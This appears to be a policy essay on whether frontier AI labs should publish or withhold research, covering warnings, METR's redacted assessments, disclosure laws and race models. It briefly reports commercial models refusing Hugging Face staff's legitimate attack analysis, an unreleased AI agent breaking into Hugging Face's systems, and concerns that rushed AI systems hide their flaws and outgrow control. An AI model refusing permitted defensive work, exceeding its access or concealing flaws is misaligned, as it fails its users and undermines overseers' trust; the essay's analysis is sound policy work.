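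Faster detection doesn't always help. When the firms trust each other moderately, it lets each wait with little loss until the other has stopped. This can ruin an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once. Detection has to become faster still before stopping first is worthwhile again.

### Anthropic's Mythos warning

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders patch the affected systems. Ding uses this announcement as the leading example of a warning that also advertises a technical advance.

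OpenAI responded publicly within two weeks. On April 14 it expanded a programme it had run since February, which gives trusted users access to its models for cybersecurity. In an interview, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing".

GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on several tests, so the lead was clearly contestable and the warning could have spurred a rival. But GPT-5.5's release soon after the announcement is poor evidence that the warning made OpenAI speed up, because the model already existed and the warning could at most have changed its release date. Expanding access for defenders is also different from accelerating research. Ding concludes that public records can't settle whether the announcement affected OpenAI's schedule. Finding out would require comparing what OpenAI did next with its training and compute plans from before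 April 7.

The announcement also differed from the warnings in Ding's model by including benchmark results, so OpenAI could see part of Anthropic's progress directly and had less need to infer it from the danger. Anthropic left the details of unpatched vulnerabilities out of the announcement and shared them through coordinated disclosure, which gives software makers time to fix a flaw before the public hears of it. Defenders needed those details, though attackers could have used them too. The benchmark scores were much less useful for patching software.

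Altman's remark points to a real weakness in the argument that voluntary warnings must lower risk. If a frightening announcement attracts customers and investors, a lab might make it even when rivals' reactions create more risk than the warning helps defenders prevent. Anthropic's willingness to speak therefore does not prove that its warning made anyone safer. But the remark is not evidence that the warning did harm either, since the vulnerabilities were real and a warning can help defenders even if it is also good marketing.

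### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort

A rumour set off a much clearer reaction that September. In a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI wrote that on September 1 it heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, had been solved. It then set its newest internal model to work on all the open ones. On September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, they solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether solutions to the equations describing how fluids move can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives the number of agents as 10,000.

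The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using AI to work on the same problem. They had a computer-checked proof of a key step but were still turning it into something people could read. Buckmaster told Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem. He alleges that after hearing about the pair's work, OpenAI turned to "forcing", the often neglected version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI denied all allegations about the origins of its proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

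In both accounts, OpenAI heard a rumour and made a major effort within days, but they differ on what else it learned. If OpenAI heard only that somebody had succeeded, a sign of progress was enough to make it commit thousands of agents. If it also learned which version of the problem to attack, it received some know-how, and the episode is weaker evidence about the effect of revealing progress alone.

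Either way, the rumour had the features that, according to theory, spur a rival. It suggested that AI could now solve such problems, and the credit was still available because nobody had published a solution. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not chosen to reveal their progress, so a policy of making no announcements would not have prevented the reaction.

OpenAI also credited a "step change" in its internal model, so the rumour was not the only cause. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that this model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and a lab with a much better model might soon have tried famous problems anyway. Work on a theorem is also far easier to start at short notice than a new training run, because the lab already has the model and the chips. The episode is therefore good evidence that news of a rival can redirect a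 lab's effort within days, but weak evidence that it can bring forward the next generation of models.

The dispute may make people more secretive. Axios notes that it raised the question of whether researchers can safely use a frontier lab's tools on unpublished discoveries. A mathematician who fears having to race the company that supplies the tools has good reason to keep a promising result secret until the paper is ready.

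## What leading labs publish and what they hold back

In April 2018, OpenAI still published most of its AI research. In its charter, issued that month, it said it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing in the future, while sharing safety and policy research would become more important. It did not mention competition as a reason to publish less, and it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival's values were good enough, so a rival could hardly rely on the promise.

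OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its design and the mixture of text it had learned from. The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 left out all of these, as well as the hardware and training method. OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, without saying how much each counted. Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time and that safety would matter more later. In his 2016 email, he had argued for becoming less open on safety grounds.

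Anthropic gave a different reason the same month. It wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally did not publish capability research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It had also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Withholding research protects a company's lead as well as the public, so it is weak evidence of the company's motives. Holding back a product is better evidence of concern about safety because the company loses sales.

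Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay about unpublished safety work, summarises the report. Former researchers said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models. These motives are separate, since a competitor may learn nothing about training from a paper about a weakness in Gemini. After a six-month embargo, publishing a method also does almost no harm to a lab's lead over close rivals, who would usually have worked it out by then.

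Labs also withhold information for security reasons. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can't tell how much of what it withholds belongs in each group.

### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100, giving one point for each listed kind of information they disclose, from training data to how people use their products. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. The average score was 41, down 17 points in a year, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from CRFM, the Stanford centre that helps run the project. IBM scored highest, with 95, while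 xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

Part of the fall occurred because the researchers added new indicators and raised the standard for several old ones. Companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped submitting reports, so the researchers collected its public information themselves, with help from an AI agent.

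The scores for basic facts about the models are the most relevant to withholding research. Google, OpenAI, Amazon, xAI, Midjourney and Mistral got no points in this category, which includes a model's size and design. Companies also tended to disclose little about their training data, as they had in both earlier editions.

The total score is a poor guide to how much a rival could learn. DeepSeek scored only 32 even though it had published R1's weights and training method. IBM mainly serves businesses and isn't competing to build the most capable model, so it loses less by being open. The results are also getting old. CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models behind the scores, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. All three companies have since released several generations of models.

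### Capability results, safety research and evidence of danger

The leading labs publish far more about what their models can do than about how they train them. Test scores help sell a model, so nearly every release comes with a page of them. Labs rarely publish scores for models they use only internally, and leaving these out can change estimates of progress. Mowshowitz notes that counting more of them raised one estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

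OpenAI publishes some of its safety research, but accounts differ on how much. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company published most of its work on existential risk. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing mostly practical work on problems such as hate speech and self-harm. Steven Adler, another former employee, reported pushback against publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao had felt no such pressure but warned that other employees might.

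An Anthropic researcher told the essay's author in late 2023 that the company had a policy of publishing safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another later said that researchers were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. The effort of writing papers may explain much of what stays private at every lab. A small improvement to a known method can be valuable inside a company but not seem worth a month of someone's time to write up.

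Labs also share some information with each other privately. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The public description of the agreement doesn't appear to cover methods for making models safer, so a lab could learn that a rival's model had become dangerous without learning what the rival did about it.

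Evidence of danger sometimes reaches the public directly, as with Anthropic's Mythos warning, but much of it appears in risk reports that companies write about themselves. A company can withhold information from such a report by redacting passages or by summarising evidence without including it. Anthropic redacted passages in its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) read the original and judged whether the redactions were reasonable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February risk report, but noted that the report relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey that the public could not see.

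The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave less detail than the private version about how much AI had sped up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was considerable but less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The small difference matters because doubling the rate of progress is part of the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

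Governments can also check such claims by testing models, but this depends on the company's cooperation. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns more broadly that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private over public disclosure.

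### The evidence Anthropic redacted

One dispute over disclosure concerns a November 2026 assessment in which METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data.

Anthropic let METR see data on each main stage of training and the compute devoted to it, along with test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

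METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but says Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. According to METR, Anthropic explained that the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

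According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check much of METR's finding that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration. Anthropic's reason is plausible here, because a rival that knew what was slowing a leading lab's research, and what wasn't, would know better where to spend its money. But a government deciding whether to intervene would want the same information.

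Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions on X. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

The reasons are hard to separate because they justify the same redactions. Information that helps OpenAI catch up with Anthropic costs Anthropic money and may also speed up the whole field. Anthropic let METR publish the headline estimate, which shows progress but not how the company achieved it. Publishing the estimate fits Anthropic's explanation, although a company preparing to sell shares also has little reason to hide how quickly its products are improving.

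A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on the company's behalf on December 4 in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify. White called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

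The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but saw no reason why Anthropic could not show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and said the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

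Byrne's request resembles the private channel in Ding's model, which lets a lab report a danger to people who can act on it, but not to its rivals. White's letter explains why publication might help other developers but not why a confidential copy would. Anthropic may fear that a committee would leak the material, but the letter does not make that argument.

### Terms for outside assessors

On October 15, 2026, three weeks before METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, such as SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

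OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

METR had worked under several other arrangements before these. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had redacted from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected METR's conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR did not have to leave out anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Anthropic had a full veto over the later *Review of the "Misalignment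 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but removed nothing.

| Work by outside assessors | What the company could do before publication | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | OpenAI reviewed the text | Some details, none of which affected the conclusions |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it | Nothing |
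| METR on the pace of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, with no veto | To be seen |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, announced November 2026 | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | To be seen |

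Anthropic removed nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, even though it had the most power over that publication, and removed a great deal from a later assessment over which it had less. The subject matter probably explains this better than the contract does. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the later assessment drew on training data that would be very valuable to a competitor. An assessor's right to publish therefore matters most when the evidence about danger is also know-how, and companies then have the strongest reason to limit that right.

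An important protection in the November assessment was METR's right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it. Without that right, readers might have mistaken the published measurements for the whole case. They still can't check reasoning that relies on the redacted information, but the disclosure helps them identify that reasoning.

Delays can matter as much as redactions. If a lab's models double in ability every four months, a report published four months late describes models half as capable as the lab's current ones. Under its new agreements, OpenAI can request a delay but not require one, though an assessor that hopes to be invited back may find it hard to refuse.

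### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

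The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

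Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what information the three shared and what OpenAI had allowed them to share. The two accounts could both be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to disclose, and a company can enforce a genuine rule in a way that frightens other staff. Either way, employees who don't know what they may disclose will probably tell assessors less. OpenAI announced its new agreements with METR and the other assessors about a month later, so it had not given up on outside assessment, but such agreements help little if employees are afraid to answer the assessors' questions.

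### What the law requires

California and New York require the largest developers to disclose how they manage serious risks, but neither state requires them to publish their training methods. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

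Some disclosures under SB 53 go only to the state. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries matter because a lab may use a model for months before releasing it.

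The law lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The rule is much like METR's right to disclose redactions, except that the developer writes the description itself.

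SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to people in the company with the power to investigate. It does not extend this protection to reports made to private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who brings the same concern to one has to rely on other laws or on the company's permission.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish. A similar law in Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

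The European Union's AI Act goes further on training. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained on. Regulators can also ask for technical documentation that covers training methods and compute, but they must keep any trade secrets in it confidential. European law therefore already lets public authorities see a lab's know-how without showing it to competitors, which is roughly how Byrne wants Anthropic to treat the redacted evidence.

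## Whether a leading lab should withhold its research

Laws in California, New York and the European Union let a lab keep its training methods secret from competitors. Some people want leading labs to do so to protect their lead. Others would withhold only research that is dangerous in anyone's hands, and some would publish safety research and keep the rest secret. Critics of secrecy think the labs already hide far too much.

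### Keeping a lead to spend on safety

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that a lead gives a lab time to make superintelligence safe, and that the lab loses this time if it gives away its methods. His example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who spent 1939 and 1940 urging colleagues to keep fission results secret, at first with little success. In the fall of 1940 Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite would work in a reactor, and this time the Americans kept the result secret. German physicists got discouraging results from their own graphite measurements and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Keeping Fermi's result secret may have delayed Germany considerably, because its physicists had no other way to learn it.

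AI labs' rivals have ways to catch up besides reading published papers, and a lab that can't keep its secrets gains little by not publishing them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of AI research, concluded that China's Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, cites a July 2026 break-in at OpenAI, in which a cybersecurity startup called Hacktron took control of two employee accounts. Anthropic says Chinese labs are close behind because of distillation and loopholes in export controls, neither of which depends on published papers.

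Aschenbrenner agrees that security is terrible but thinks it can improve. People at quantitative trading firms told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. He guesses that only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough. He would accept a 10 percent slowdown in research from strict security, since a lead that thieves can take is worth nothing. A lab that accepted the slowdown alone would fall behind other American labs, so he wants them all to adopt strict security, with government help.

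Trading firms are an optimistic comparison because they don't usually have to defend themselves against foreign intelligence services. But China probably doesn't have all of the labs' secrets. Alibaba would have had little reason to distill Claude, as it allegedly did, if it could run a stolen copy.

The AI 2040 transparency plan includes rough guesses about leaks, which suggest how much of a lab's lead secrecy can protect. A year of new methods is worth about five months to a rival that can use them all. Releasing only redacted reports from a secure site would preserve about one month more of the lead than publishing those methods would. Also stopping the researchers from leaving would raise that to about two and a half months. A lab that only stopped publishing would preserve less than a month.

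Harjas draws a more radical conclusion from poor security. If someone stole an AI that could do research by itself, the leader would lose its lead just when it needed it, so Harjas thinks American labs shouldn't build more advanced AI until they can stop a state-backed attack. This argument is hard to reject for anyone who values a lead because it gives time for safety work, since the theft would leave the leader no time to pause.

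### Withholding methods that are dangerous in anyone's hands

A method for breaking into computers is dangerous to publish whether or not AI development is a winner-take-all race. OpenAI and Anthropic withheld research for this kind of reason in December 2026. On December 2, three American cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but that one of them, the NSA, wanted military and classified networks to move to new encryption faster. OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that unreleased models had found the weaknesses. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies will not publish their methods and will switch systems by mid-2027.

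The secrecy did harm within days. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly. Conflicting warnings rattled markets, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) calls panic an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade, and complains that the government would not say which encryption was weak and that the experts who could explain were staying quiet.

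A lab can reply that it could give a clearer warning without revealing the method. But naming the weak systems would help attackers as well as defenders, because anyone with a good enough model would know which systems to target. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI #197* that discoveries like these could be much worse if closed American models did not have a large lead.

This kind of secrecy can only be temporary. Two companies' models have already found weaknesses, so a third company's may soon do the same. Withholding research gives defenders time to replace what is broken, and its value depends on whether they finish before attackers catch up.

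### Whom withholding slows

Commey (2026) models that race between attackers and defenders in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* A lab has finished a model that is useful for both attack and defence. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses among four policies:

- keep the model on the lab's servers and control who uses it
- give it to selected defenders first, and release the weights to everyone later
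- release the weights immediately, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove
- release the weights immediately with few restrictions

If the lab keeps control of its model, outsiders look for a substitute. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal the weights, distill the model or use a foreign one. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, often lack the resources to do the same. Opportunistic attackers have almost none of these options and depend on easy public access.

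In the model, each group finds a substitute at a steady rate λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). This is also the share of the model's usefulness that a release adds for that group, because people who already have a substitute gain nothing. Commey's illustrative rates give these figures for one year after the decision:

| Group | Rate (λ) | Average time to a substitute | Has one after a year | What release adds |
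|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Very long | Almost none | Almost everything |

Withholding research slows opportunistic attackers most, defenders less, and sophisticated attackers least. This order can change with how quickly each group finds substitutes. If defenders find them at a rate of 1.5 and sophisticated attackers at 0.2, releasing the research adds 82 percent for those attackers and only 22 percent for defenders.

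Release may be unwise even if defenders gain the most from it, since one attack may do more harm than many defenders can prevent. In Commey's results, permanent control is best when opportunistic misuse would be severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes. Release does better when those attackers find them quickly and many defenders can use their access for protection. If an enemy state already has an equivalent model, control takes a tool away from defenders but not from the state, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough misuse by others.

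With the baseline numbers, letting defenders go first narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, a defender-first period in 31 percent, permanent control in 18 percent and release with few restrictions in 7 percent. These shares are weak evidence about the real world because they depend on the ranges Commey chose. Permanent control was best in 8 percent of cases when the ranges were narrow and 32 percent when they were wide.

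The model is more useful for working out whether a head start for defenders is long enough. Suppose defenders finish their protection at a rate μ, and the lab waits τ years before releasing the model. The chance that a defender finishes before the release and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute is

p = μ/(μ + λ) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

If defenders need five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers have the rate in the table, a three-month wait works 42 percent of the time and a one-year wait 70 percent. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, a one-year wait works 11 percent of the time, and waiting longer barely helps. Encryption is slow to replace, so keeping the December discoveries secret may work as poorly as waiting does in the second case.

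Commey also describes an incident in which restrictions hindered a defender. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on commercial models and having a private model ready for emergencies.

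Commey's paper is about releasing finished weights, and a research paper is harder to misuse because applying it takes chips and engineers. But the same question applies to methods. The closest rivals often discover a method on their own within weeks, distant developers take longer, and academics without large computers may never discover it. A lab that stops publishing therefore tends to delay its closest competitors least and outside safety researchers most.

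### The case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo used to think openness would produce a race that somebody reckless would win, but in April 2025 he explained why he had changed his mind in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expected the first company with AGI to hide it for months while using it to build stronger AI. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and company leaders and a few officials would decide which of those people's warnings to believe.

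Kokotajlo thinks such a group would probably make a catastrophic mistake. Rushed development is likely to produce at least a few systems that try to hide their flaws, and one such failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If the AI did obey the group, its members would have unprecedented power and many temptations to abuse it, for instance to avoid a trial for their earlier decisions.

Events in 2026 support part of this. OpenAI's investigation found that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so a model can do damage before outsiders know it exists. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that labs often run models internally without safeguards. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources said that AI's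 power was outgrowing human control dangerously fast. Those sources are worried insiders whose view may not be typical of the staff.

Kokotajlo would keep weights and code private. He wants companies to post their internal models' best test scores once they pass some threshold, and to publish a safety case, a document arguing that their systems don't endanger the public. Employees could criticise the safety case openly, and at least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models. He expects this to put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems.

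One objection is that these measures would help rivals, who could infer from scores and employees' comments which research directions work. Outside access would also make distillation easier. Kokotajlo answers that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China will find out through spying. He notes that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress.

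His answer applies better to China than to American competitors, which have no spy agencies. A rumour was also enough for OpenAI to redirect thousands of agents to Navier–Stokes within days, which suggests that a lab is not always going as fast as it can. Distillation is easier to control. A hundred dishonest researchers would each have to take 40 million tokens to match the 4 billion that DeepSeek used to distill R1, and a company that monitored them should notice.

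The essay therefore argues for revealing progress and evidence of danger, but leaves room for keeping training methods secret. The AI Futures Project has since become more ambitious. By July 2026, it wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040, force labs to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

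### Publishing safety work and holding back the rest

OpenAI's charter, Anthropic's early statements and Bostrom all favour sharing safety research more freely than capability research. A rival's accident could hurt everyone, so even a purely self-interested leader gains from making its rivals safer.

A lab that publishes only its safety research can still speed up capability research, because much safety work also makes better products. *On closed-door AI safety research* uses the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers meant it to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots possible, which brought in money for more capability research.

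The problem with letting a lab decide case by case is that it also has bad reasons for calling safety work too sensitive to share. According to the essay, a lab may want to be the only one with a safe product, or the only one ready when regulation tightens. It may also hide a safety method it finds too expensive to use, so that nobody can criticise it for not using it. In interviews the essay cites, people at self-driving car companies described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

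The essay also considers whether keeping safety work private might help, because other labs would have to build their own safety teams and might understand the methods better. That works only if customers or regulators demand safety, since a careless lab could otherwise skip safety work.

Before publishing a method, a leading lab can ask whether a rival with no interest in safety would adopt it. Such a rival would certainly adopt human feedback, so publishing it gives away some of the lead. The rival would probably ignore a technique for detecting deception that takes a lot of resources to use. Publishing that technique gives away little of the lead, but the most reckless developer is also the least likely to use it. It mainly helps developers who want to be careful and don't know how.

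### What one month of lead is worth

Suppose publishing cuts a leader's advantage over two tied rivals from four months to three. The contest formula, with the contest sensitivity κ, gives the leader's chance of winning with each advantage. Gan also assumes that the winner's prize is half of what the labs stand to gain, and that the labs share the other half equally if there is no catastrophe. With three labs, the prize is then worth three times each lab's share of the other half, so the leader's expected gain is proportional to 3p + 1, where p is its chance of winning.

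A catastrophe would leave the leader with nothing, so publishing can make up for the loss by making a catastrophe less likely. The last two rows of this table show how much publishing would have to reduce the danger from the two rivals, if all three labs start out equally dangerous.

| | κ = 0.075 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with a four-month lead | 40.3% | 96.5% |
| Chance of winning with a three-month lead | 38.5% | 90.9% |
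| Fall in the leader's expected gain | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| Cut in rivals' danger that makes up for it, if the chance of catastrophe is 75% | 3% | 5% |
| The same, if the chance of catastrophe is 25% | 13% | 23% |

A leader that thinks catastrophe likely should give up a month of its lead for a modest improvement in its rivals' safety. One that thinks catastrophe less likely needs a much larger improvement, such as making two rivals' models 23 percent less dangerous, which few papers achieve. But if other people's corrections and ideas speed up the leader as much as publishing speeds up its rivals, the leader's odds of arriving first don't change.

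Losing the last month of its lead lowers the leader's chance of winning more than losing the fourth. Going from a one-month lead to none lowers that chance from 58 to 33 percent at κ = 1, and from 91 to 33 percent at κ = 3. The leading American labs are only weeks apart, so a lab that believes the race has a finish line has good reason to guard a method that its closest competitor doesn't already know.

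### What to publish

The verdicts below are for a leading lab that wants to win but also to avoid a catastrophe. The first column applies if the first lab to reach a finish line wins for good, and the second applies if competition continues.

| | Winner-take-all | Continuing competition |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Withhold. A few weeks may decide who wins, and the losers get no second chance. | Publish after a delay. A month costs little, and outsiders find mistakes and add ideas. |
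| Capability results | Tell governments and assessors, not the public. News of a small lead makes close rivals hurry. | Publish. Customers need the results, and labs can trust each other's restraint only if they can see it. |
| Safety methods | Publish, unless the method would also give a rival a large gain in capability. Whoever wins should have it. | Publish. An accident at any lab hurts the others, and useful products built on the method are a tolerable cost. |
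| Evidence of danger | Report it confidentially, and warn the people who can protect against it. Add no test scores. | Publish once defenders have had time to act. Users can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. |

Methods that make attacks easy are an exception in both columns, because being in a long race doesn't make them safer to spread.

Whether AI development is a winner-take-all race affects the case for withholding training methods and capability results far more than the case for withholding safety methods. A lab that is unsure whether the race is winner-take-all can therefore still publish most safety methods.

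### Where the lab's interest and the public's part

When publishing lowers a leader's chance of winning, another lab's chance rises by the same amount. The leader counts this as a loss, but the public loses only if the other lab would do worse.

Suppose disaster is 5 percentage points more likely if a rival wins than if the leader does. Publishing then raises the overall chance of disaster by 0.09 points at κ = 0.075 and by 0.28 points at κ = 1, so it would be justified for the public if the research itself made disaster a third of a point less likely. If the chance of disaster starts at 25 percent, the lab would want a reduction of about 1.9 or 3.3 points, depending on κ. The public would therefore accept publication in many cases where the lab would refuse.

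Aschenbrenner's argument narrows this difference if the leader would use its lead to be careful. In Gan's two scenarios, if one of three racing labs takes an extra month, the chance of catastrophe falls by about 0.7 percentage points from 75 percent, or 0.4 points from 25 percent. Losing that month would harm the public more than the change in who wins. But this harm occurs only if the lab would have taken the extra month, and a promise to pause later is hard to check.

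Labs can also be too open for the public's good. As Commey points out, a company may release weights to undercut a competitor's product or set a technical standard, while other people are harmed by the misuse. Companies also have a commercial incentive to control access, because it brings in subscriptions whether or not it makes anyone safer.

A company also has conflicting motives for revealing its progress. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a company might hide a sudden acceleration to keep its government from taking control of the project, or publicize it to persuade competitors to give up. Neither motive has much to do with what the public needs to know.

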